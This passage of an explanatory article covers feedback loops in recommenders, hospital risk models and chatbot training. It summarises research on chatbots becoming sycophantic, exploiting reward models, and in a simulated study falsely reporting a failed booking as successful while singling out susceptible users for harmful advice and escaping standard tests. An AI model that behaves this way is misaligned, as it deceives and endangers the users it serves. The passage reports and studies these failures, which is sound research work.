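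More accurate recommenders did this faster. A system that accurately predicts what a user likes best keeps showing it, and each showing makes the user like it more. Adding a little randomness to an accurate system sped the process up, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew even faster than that of the current favourites. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed it.

A steady supply of new items helped more. It stopped the drift for the random recommender and for two standard methods that keep trying unfamiliar items, but not for the two recommenders that were given perfect information about the user. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining new items with continuous random exploration.

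Their conclusion depends heavily on how they assumed people behave. In the model, interest in an item has no upper limit, and repeated exposure pushes it towards an extreme even when suggestions are random. Real people get bored, so the simulation is more useful for comparing recommenders than for predicting what happens to users.

### What experiments on YouTube found

Recent studies of real recommendations have mostly looked at political videos, and several found small effects. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) examines what people would have watched if they had simply followed YouTube's suggestions. The study used the viewing histories of 125 real users and deliberately over-represented far-right viewers. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account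 then continued with the user's real history, while the others followed suggestions from the sidebar or the homepage for another 60 videos.

The accounts that followed the suggestions ended up with videos that were, on average, less partisan than those of the real users. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the earlier history was. They stayed on the homepage for longer.

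Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), including Chaney and Stewart, measured people's opinions directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos in a row. Some participants got suggestions in which three of the four videos took the same side as the last one, while the rest got an even split. In the fourth experiment, participants watched assigned sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

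The slanted suggestions changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Liu and colleagues stress that the result covers sessions of 15 to 30 minutes. The effects could differ over months of exposure or in a small group of susceptible people.

In contrast, a study by Haroon and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users towards extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that audits using automated accounts lack a comparison with what users would have chosen for themselves. A person who prefers extreme videos may receive extreme suggestions and still watch fewer extreme videos by following those suggestions than by searching.

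### Why simulations and field studies disagree

The field studies measured the effect of recommendations, while the simulations mostly measured the effect of retraining the recommender on the resulting data. In Liu's experiments, participants' clicks never changed the network of suggestions, which the team had copied from YouTube and edited beforehand. Hosseinmardi's accounts changed their own suggestions, but the roughly 1,300 viewing runs in the main experiment could hardly alter the model that YouTube trains on billions of users. Neither team could have detected a slow narrowing as the recommender was repeatedly retrained. The single-training case in Chaney's simulation is closer to what the field studies tested, and the excess overlap soon disappeared in that case too.

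Real users also have other ways of finding things. Jiang's simulated user sees only what the system suggests, but many viewers of political videos arrive through subscriptions or links on other sites. These other routes weaken the loop. Veprikov and colleagues expect a self-reinforcing loop when people use predictions heavily and follow them closely, and researchers build that behavior into many simulations as an assumption.

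Chaney and colleagues also measured a different outcome, the overlap between users' choices, whereas the YouTube studies measured partisanship. If users all drifted towards the same few moderate channels, that would count as narrowing in the simulation but as a reassuring result in the audit. YouTube also changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so later audits can't show what the earlier version did.

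The small effects therefore count most against models in which exposure steadily pushes tastes to extremes. They are much weaker evidence against the kind of narrowing that Chaney and colleagues found with fixed tastes, which these studies did not measure.

### Paying for the missing cases

The direct remedy is randomised exploration, meaning that the system sometimes makes a choice it would otherwise reject in order to see the result. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants. Its model rates 800 as safe, and all of them get loans. It rates 200 as risky, and the bank now lends to a random tenth of them. The numbers are invented:

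| Model's rating | Applicants | Would default | Chance of a loan | Loans made | Defaults recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | 40 | 100% | 800 | 40 |
| Risky | 200 | 60 | 10% | 20 | 6 |

If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000, the bank loses $16,000 overall on the 20 exploratory loans, which is what it pays for the information. The loss may be worth it if the bank discovers that some of the applicants it has been refusing, like the taxi drivers, are good customers. In other fields, the burden of exploration falls on people who never agreed to it. A hospital can't withhold a treatment at random from patients it believes need it, and random patrols may mean more police stops for people in quiet districts.

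### Weighting the records

Exploration alone doesn't make the dataset representative. The bank's records show 46 defaults in 820 loans, or 5.6%, while the true rate among all applicants is 10%. The remedy is to weight each record by the inverse of its chance of being observed:

estimated rate = sum of (outcome ÷ chance of being observed) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ chance of being observed)

The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. A loan to a safe applicant has a weight of 1, and a loan to a risky one has a weight of 10 because it stands for ten similar applicants. The weighted defaults sum to 40 + 6 × 10 = 100, and the weighted loans sum to 800 + 20 × 10 = 1,000. The estimated default rate is therefore 100 / 1,000 = 10%, which is correct.

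Survey statisticians call this approach Horvitz–Thompson weighting. The urn repair is a version of it that discards records from the over-observed district instead of multiplying records from the under-observed group, as the bank does. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both make their simulated recommendations more useful and reduce the excess overlap.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. With 20 exploratory loans, chance could easily produce four or eight defaults instead of six, making the estimate 8% or 12%. If the bank explored with only 1% of risky applicants, it would make two loans, each with a weight of 100, and the estimate could only be 4%, 14% or 24%. Developers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, which brings back some of the bias.

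Weighting also fails completely for cases that had no chance of being observed, because there are no records to weight. Where records do exist, weighting requires knowing how likely each one was to be observed. A recommender can log what it showed and how likely it was to show it, if its developers planned for that in advance. When a loan officer approves people on a hunch, there is no record of how likely each approval was.

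### Users kept outside the loop

A holdout group is a random set of users whose experience doesn't depend on the model. On a film site, for example, they might see the newest titles in random order while everyone else gets personal recommendations. Comparing the two groups over time shows how much the system has changed people's behaviour, and the holdout group's clicks give cleaner data for testing a new model.

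These users get a worse service, possibly for years, so companies have a reason to keep the group small. A site with a million users that holds out 1% has 10,000 people to learn from. That is enough to measure a common habit to within about one percentage point, but a film that one user in 10,000 would choose gets about one viewer in this group. The group may not be fully outside the loop, because its members hear about films from friends who follow the recommendations, and studios make more of the kinds of film that the system recommends most.

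Even an imperfect holdout could test what the short experiments on YouTube couldn't, if the company kept it running through several rounds of retraining. Outside researchers can't set one up, because only the company decides what its users see.

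## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

A hospital's model can change the outcomes it predicts. The hospital does learn what happened to its patients, whereas a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but retraining on the hospital's records can still make the model less accurate. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results die under routine care. When a model flags the pattern, staff give these patients extra treatment, and only 20 of every 100 die. The new records show a 20% death rate for the same pattern, so a model retrained on them will rate it as half as dangerous as it is under routine care.

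That warning was self-defeating: it helped prevent the outcome it predicted. A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause its outcome, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who a model predicts will die. Fybish and Susnjak point out that retraining makes a model underestimate risk after self-defeating predictions and overestimate it after self-fulfilling ones.

### Warnings that prevent deaths

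Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the self-defeating loop with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from Boston and New York. They split the records into ten periods, trained a model on the first to predict deaths, and applied it to the second. For some of the deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the record to "survived", as if staff had acted on the warning and saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. After each retraining, they set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths.

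At the lowest setting, one in 20 correct warnings saved a life. After one retraining, the model correctly raised no alarm for 27% of survivors (its specificity), compared with 44% for a model whose predictions had not changed any outcomes. That is 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560.

In a second simulation, the hospital first used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, and this altered the training data for a new model that predicted deaths. The table gives specificity by the share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome:

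| Model | None | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death model, average over all retrainings | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| New death model, after a kidney model | 63% | 58% | 54% |

In both rows, most of the damage appears at 5%, and increasing successful warnings tenfold adds less further damage. In the second row, the 5% setting changed only 18 of 1,074 deaths, so prevented deaths may not be the whole cause. Both simulations also included neglect, in which patients died because staff relied on a model's low-risk prediction. In the retraining simulation, this happened to 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, however many warnings succeeded. To catch 90% of recorded deaths, a retrained model then has to flag patients who look healthy, which produces many false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining made models worse even with little or no neglect, but neglect's contribution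 could still be large. In the kidney simulation, neglect affected only 1% of the patients whose kidney injury the model had missed, so it probably matters less there.

In the version published in 2023, the model that was retrained once lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, and the new model for predicting death lost 8 to 15%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

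A third simulation ran both models at once. When staff acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction no longer applied. The number of outdated death predictions rose from 141 to 6,962 as the share of correct warnings that staff acted on rose from 10% to 75%. Hospitals can fix this by making new predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes, without altering the training data.

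Models that only diagnose are safer. Treatment can't change whether a bone was broken when the X-ray was taken, so the label stays correct.

### False alarms that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-fulfilling loop. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicts a patient's death, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment and dies. Their data covered 31,269 intensive-care stays, about a tenth of which ended in death. The first model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. The team then updated the model about 50 times, changing a survivor's label to "died" whenever the current version wrongly predicted that patient's death.

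The false-alarm rate kept climbing, but the AUC stayed stable. The AUC, a common measure, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. It depends only on the ranking of patients, so it doesn't change when a model raises everyone's score by the same amount.

In another test, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year on altered records. But it did much worse than one updated on clean records, so refusing to retrain also has a downside. Performance fell most when models were trained only on the latest data, and including the original data slowed the decline. Earlier research had recommended training on the past year alone because such models adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system.

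These experiments mostly show the worst case. If 10% of patients would die anyway and every false alarm led to a death, a false-alarm rate of 20% would raise the death rate to 28%, which any hospital would notice. Adam and colleagues found that the loop was much weaker when clinicians were sceptical of the model.

In their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues studied choices that developers control. They compared two alarm thresholds. The one that scored best at launch gave false alarms for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold, which gave false alarms for 9%, scored lower at first but led to better models after several years of updates. Simple models also degraded less, because large networks fitted the false labels more closely.

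Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which nobody sees its predictions. Such a trial can't reveal either loop, because the predictions don't change any outcomes.

### Evidence from working hospitals

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn when patients on its medical wards are getting worse. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The team then used these observations to choose values for a simulation of retraining. In the most realistic setting, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient.

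In the Toronto study, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up. In Vaid's simulation, the AUC fell by 9.5% after one retraining, with half as many successful warnings. The Toronto figure is more credible for an ordinary ward because the study used inputs from one. But its retraining was also simulated, and AUC can fail to reflect a rise in false alarms.

In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) found a similar distortion in records from King's College Hospital in London. They tested how well haemoglobin level and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and a low level can be a sign of dangerous bleeding, yet it predicted death no better than chance. Age, which nobody can treat, was a far better predictor. They attribute this to staff noticing low haemoglobin and treating the cause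 in time. Alternatively, many patients may have a mild, long-standing shortage that would not kill them within a day. If the first explanation is right, even a hospital's first model learns from records that successful treatment has already altered.

A new model's accuracy can also depend on the model it replaces. In the opening example, the retrained model's figure of 20% is correct as long as the old warnings continue. If the hospital switches them off and the new model gives no warning, 40 patients die. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of replacement mathematically. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the same concern about a risk score in Scotland, where family doctors could already see the previous version and might act on it.

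The more a model helps patients, the more it distorts the records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, cites two studies in which deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were 17% and 18.7% lower with AI alerts. Neither was a randomised trial. The second compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts waited longer. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, so staffing could explain some of the difference. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many AI warning systems have had no effect on mortality. A system that prevents no deaths leaves the death records unchanged, so it may do less harm to the next model trained on them than an effective system would.

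### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these loops a general theory. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. A model's performative risk is its average loss, or prediction error, on the data that its own use produces:

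PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

The theory distinguishes two goals:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. Here each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

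ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to the model, because each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is therefore an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. For squared error, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1.

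The opening example shows both convergence and its failure. Let the model predict one number, the death rate for patients with the dangerous blood pattern, and let staff give more care the higher that number is:

death rate = 40% − 0.5 × predicted death rate

A change of one point in the prediction moves the death rate by half a point, so ε is 0.5 and retraining converges. Now suppose that staff instead treat everyone if the prediction is above 30%, which halves the death rate, and give no extra care otherwise. In both cases, each new model learns only from records collected under the previous one:

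| Model | Prediction, if care rises with predicted risk | Prediction, if treatment starts above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 40% |
| Later | settles at 26.7% | never settles |

With the cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can halve the death rate, so no finite ε bounds how sharply the death rate responds to the prediction. Every second model predicts a 20% death rate, so staff stop the extra treatment and 40 patients in 100 die instead of 20. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Their condition guarantees convergence, but a system that doesn't meet it may still converge.

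### Why convergence is not success

In the first version of the example, retraining ends with a model that predicts 26.7%, and 26.7% of patients die. Its calibration is perfect. But more patients die than if the hospital had never retrained:

| Model | Predicted death rate | Actual death rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, never retrained | 40% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Performatively optimal | 32.5% | 23.8% | 0.189 |
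| Performatively stable | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.196 |

The first model predicts twice as many deaths as occur, but this exaggeration gets patients the most care. The optimal model has the lowest prediction error, but it doesn't save the most lives. A hospital that wants fewer deaths therefore has to compare models by how many patients die when each is used.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. In the hospital example, this bound is 50 percentage points, while the actual distance between the two predictions is about 6. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal, and Fybish and Susnjak cite work showing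 that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, by definition, the optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable model's.

When predictions are self-fulfilling, the optimal model can be worse for people than the stable one. Suppose a bank lends to two equal groups of borrowers, of whom 70% and 30% would default if it made no forecasts. For each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the bank raises or lowers interest rates, which moves the actual default rate 0.2 points in the same direction. These numbers fit a coin-flip example by Perdomo and colleagues. The stable model predicts default rates of 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become 77% and 23%. Its error is lower because defaults are easier to predict when the rates are further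 from 50%, but the riskier group defaults more often than under the stable model.

A harmful model can also score perfectly. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients the model expects to die, every prediction of death can come true. Fybish and Susnjak describe a subtler case, in which a hospital uses a survival model to prioritise patients with slow-growing tumours for aggressive cancer treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours then die sooner, as predicted, even if the treatment would have helped them more.

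### Finding out what would have happened

Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and found many algorithms for reaching stable or optimal models, but most of the tests used theoretical models or synthetic data. For decisions with severe consequences, such as credit scoring and bail, they advise against relying on automatic retraining.

A more basic remedy is to record the action taken along with the outcome. Without that record, a patient who was saved by a warning looks the same in the data as one who was never in danger. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start tracking when and how staff act on predictions, because most other remedies depend on this information.

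Adding the action to the model's inputs isn't enough. When Vaid and colleagues marked the patients whose predictions staff had acted on, the models relied too heavily on the mark and did worse on new patients. Logan Ellis and colleagues note that doctors give blood transfusions to patients who are already in danger, so a model could learn that transfusions predict death, or even cause it.

Another option is to delete the doubtful records. Colacci and colleagues removed every patient who had an alert and stayed well, and suggest that this may help. It probably improves the ranking of patients more than the estimates of risk. In the opening example, 80 of the 100 treated patients survived, but 60 of those 80 would have survived without treatment. Deleting all 80 leaves only the 20 deaths, so the blood pattern appears to be fatal in every case.

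Developers can instead estimate what would have happened without the action. Suppose staff treated 80 of the 100 patients and 16 died, while 8 of the 20 they didn't treat died. The overall death rate is 24%, but the rate among untreated patients suggests that the risk without treatment is 40%. This works only if the two groups were equally ill. If staff skipped the patients who looked healthiest, the true risk without treatment is higher than 40%, and the records may not show what the staff saw. If staff treated everyone, there is no comparison group.

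Hospitals can remove this guesswork by withholding predictions for randomly chosen patients, as a film site does for its holdout users. Doctors still treat these patients as they see fit, but without the model's warning. Comparing these patients with the rest also shows whether the warnings help, which isn't guaranteed. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. Both changed what doctors did, but neither improved patients' outcomes. In one trial, 15.6% of patients at non-teaching hospitals died with the alerts and 8.6% without.

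Once a hospital has good evidence that its warnings save lives, withholding them is much harder to defend. In the opening example, withholding them would lead to 20 more deaths for every 100 patients with the dangerous pattern. A compromise is to introduce a model ward by ward in random order and use the wards still waiting as the comparison. Those wards provide data that the warnings haven't affected for the first retraining, but once every ward has the model, later versions again have to learn from outcomes that it helped to change.

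## When chatbots are trained on user ratings and on model-written examples

Chatbot developers deliberately feed their models' outputs back into training, whereas a hospital's warnings distort later training data as a side effect. The developers turn users' ratings into rewards and use one model's answers as training examples for the next. Both methods can spread unwanted habits. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A year later, it traced its models' increasing use of the word "goblin" to a badly designed reward and to model answers reused as training examples.

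### Ratings and examples

A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a large collection of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

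Users' ratings can supply one of those signals, but nobody has rated the answers the model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta built from the heart reactions in its Meta AI chatbot. Users gave a heart to about one reply in 1,000. The reward model learned from a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and could then estimate the chance that any new reply would get a heart.

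A chatbot trained to imitate old answers picks up whatever habits they contain, while training with a reward strengthens the habits that earn high scores, including some that only happened to accompany good answers.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

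By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

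Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how this can happen, suppose the main reward puts an honest answer one point ahead of a flattering one, while the thumbs reward and a second change each give the flattering answer 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.4 points ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

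The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well.

The trial was a weak safeguard against flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who liked being flattered could raise the model's score in the trial, just as they had in training.

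Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, on 29 April, it had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities, and one of the personalities it later offered was the source of the goblins.

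### How much the ratings contributed

OpenAI has not published a figure for how much the reward based on users' thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it listed the thumbs reward among several changes that "may have played a part" and said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Without a comparison of the update with and without that reward, the evidence is not enough to establish the common claim that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery.

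Other researchers have tested whether people's choices favour agreement at all. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to score answers in three collections where people had picked the better of two or more chatbot answers:

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
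|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are the most similar to ChatGPT users who rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because they judge answers to their own questions. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, though none of these collections includes OpenAI's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

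OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a broad effect in a test of 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic, and each test covered a single reply, so the effect could differ in long conversations with real users.

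### Targeting the users who could be swayed

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how badly rewarding a chatbot for good user ratings could go wrong (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They had language models play the users of a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B. In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, and the team trained it towards the conversations rated well and away from those rated badly.

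In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs or use violence. When every user rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it.

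The team then made most users reward sound advice instead. Even when only 2% could be swayed, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else proper advice. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

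The remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead, which is harder to notice.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward it. It does show that this kind of training can produce a model that singles out a small group of users without being instructed to, as long as something in the conversation identifies them. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o's flattery targeted particular users.

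### What happened with real users

Meta's experiment with heart reactions tested a ratings reward on the public. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and tried each on at least a million prompts from users:

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
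| 0 | none | 0.72% | none |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model therefore gave higher scores to the farewell itself. When hearts had the highest weight in training, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

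The extra farewells probably did little to please users. Even if every "bye" had doubled the chance of a heart, they would explain only about 2 percentage points of the 28-point increase. Han and colleagues found that the replies had also become more cheerful, which is a likelier reason for most of the increase. Hearts remained rare. Per 100,000 replies, the most heavily trained version received about 28 more hearts and said goodbye about 2,100 more times.

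A later Meta project reached a more cautious conclusion. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They judged predictions of thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct reward for several reasons:

- Users tend to skip the rating when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, and rate the final answer instead. The predictions therefore favour long answers over questions.
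- Ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where polite flattery is common.
- The ratio of good to bad ratings depends on the subject, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the answer.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the score of the latest reply.

Meta still used the predictions to help choose which model-written answers to use as training examples. Users' ratings can therefore also influence the next model as it learns to imitate those answers.

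The failure of the project's twelfth version was another reason for this caution. The reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7% of the time on user conversations, above the usual 50 to 65%. In a live test, however, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. Developers can reward answers in mathematics and code that pass a check, but they have no such check for whether a chatbot is good company.

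Removing a bias from the reward may not be enough. When Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. The team now cleans those conversations as well, and says that this and similar measures reduced repetitive phrases, such as "OMG" and "mind blown", by 60% in live use.

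### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a verbal habit spread between models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. OpenAI didn't find the rise alarming at the time, but it saw a larger one with GPT-5.4.

Creature words such as "goblin" were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Those answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", on average about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

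That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more common, some of the resulting answers become fine-tuning examples, and training on those examples makes the model produce the words even more readily. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

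GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit continued without the setting that produced it, but weaker evidence of how much the recycled examples contributed. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it, and OpenAI gives no results comparing training with and without those examples.

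OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words. Once someone had noticed the habit, it was easy to search for, unlike a slight tendency to give in when users object, which no particular word would reveal.

### Whether a habit grows

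A trait that passes from one model to the next doesn't necessarily get stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck. They then trained each generation on the previous one's outputs.

When the models simply imitated those outputs, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 showed clear growth. Small changes could reverse the result. With 24 starting examples, the belief in luck grew in some runs, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth round. Where a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model with the belief in luck eventually produced almost nothing but emojis.

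Preference training, which pushes a model towards one of two answers and away from the other, had a different effect. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, as if users liked each new version better. The traits they tested this way could grow round after round when each generation started from the previous one's parameters, but mostly didn't when every generation started from the original model.

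Imitation usually kept the loop gain at or below 1, while continued preference training could raise it above 1. This fits the goblin case, where a reward kept strengthening the habit and imitation could carry it forward. It also suggests a safeguard: restarting from an older model from time to time instead of always adjusting the latest one. The experiments used small amounts of data and deliberately strong traits, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to commercial training.

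### A preference hidden in numbers

Filtering out goblins is possible because the habit is visible in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with animals:

1. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves. This model was the teacher.
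2. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and left 10,000 examples.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those examples, without the instruction about wolves. Then they asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training only on numbers, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4% when Nief and colleagues trained and tested it with the model's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

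The likely reason is that the teacher and student start with the same parameters. The instruction about wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Training the student on those numbers adjusts its parameters, and because it started with the same parameters as the teacher, the adjustment also makes it more likely to mention wolves. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models.

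The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's own parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size is its rank. This is how often students trained with the default system prompt mentioned wolves:

| Rank of the add-on | Same system prompt in training and testing | System prompt removed for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
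| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

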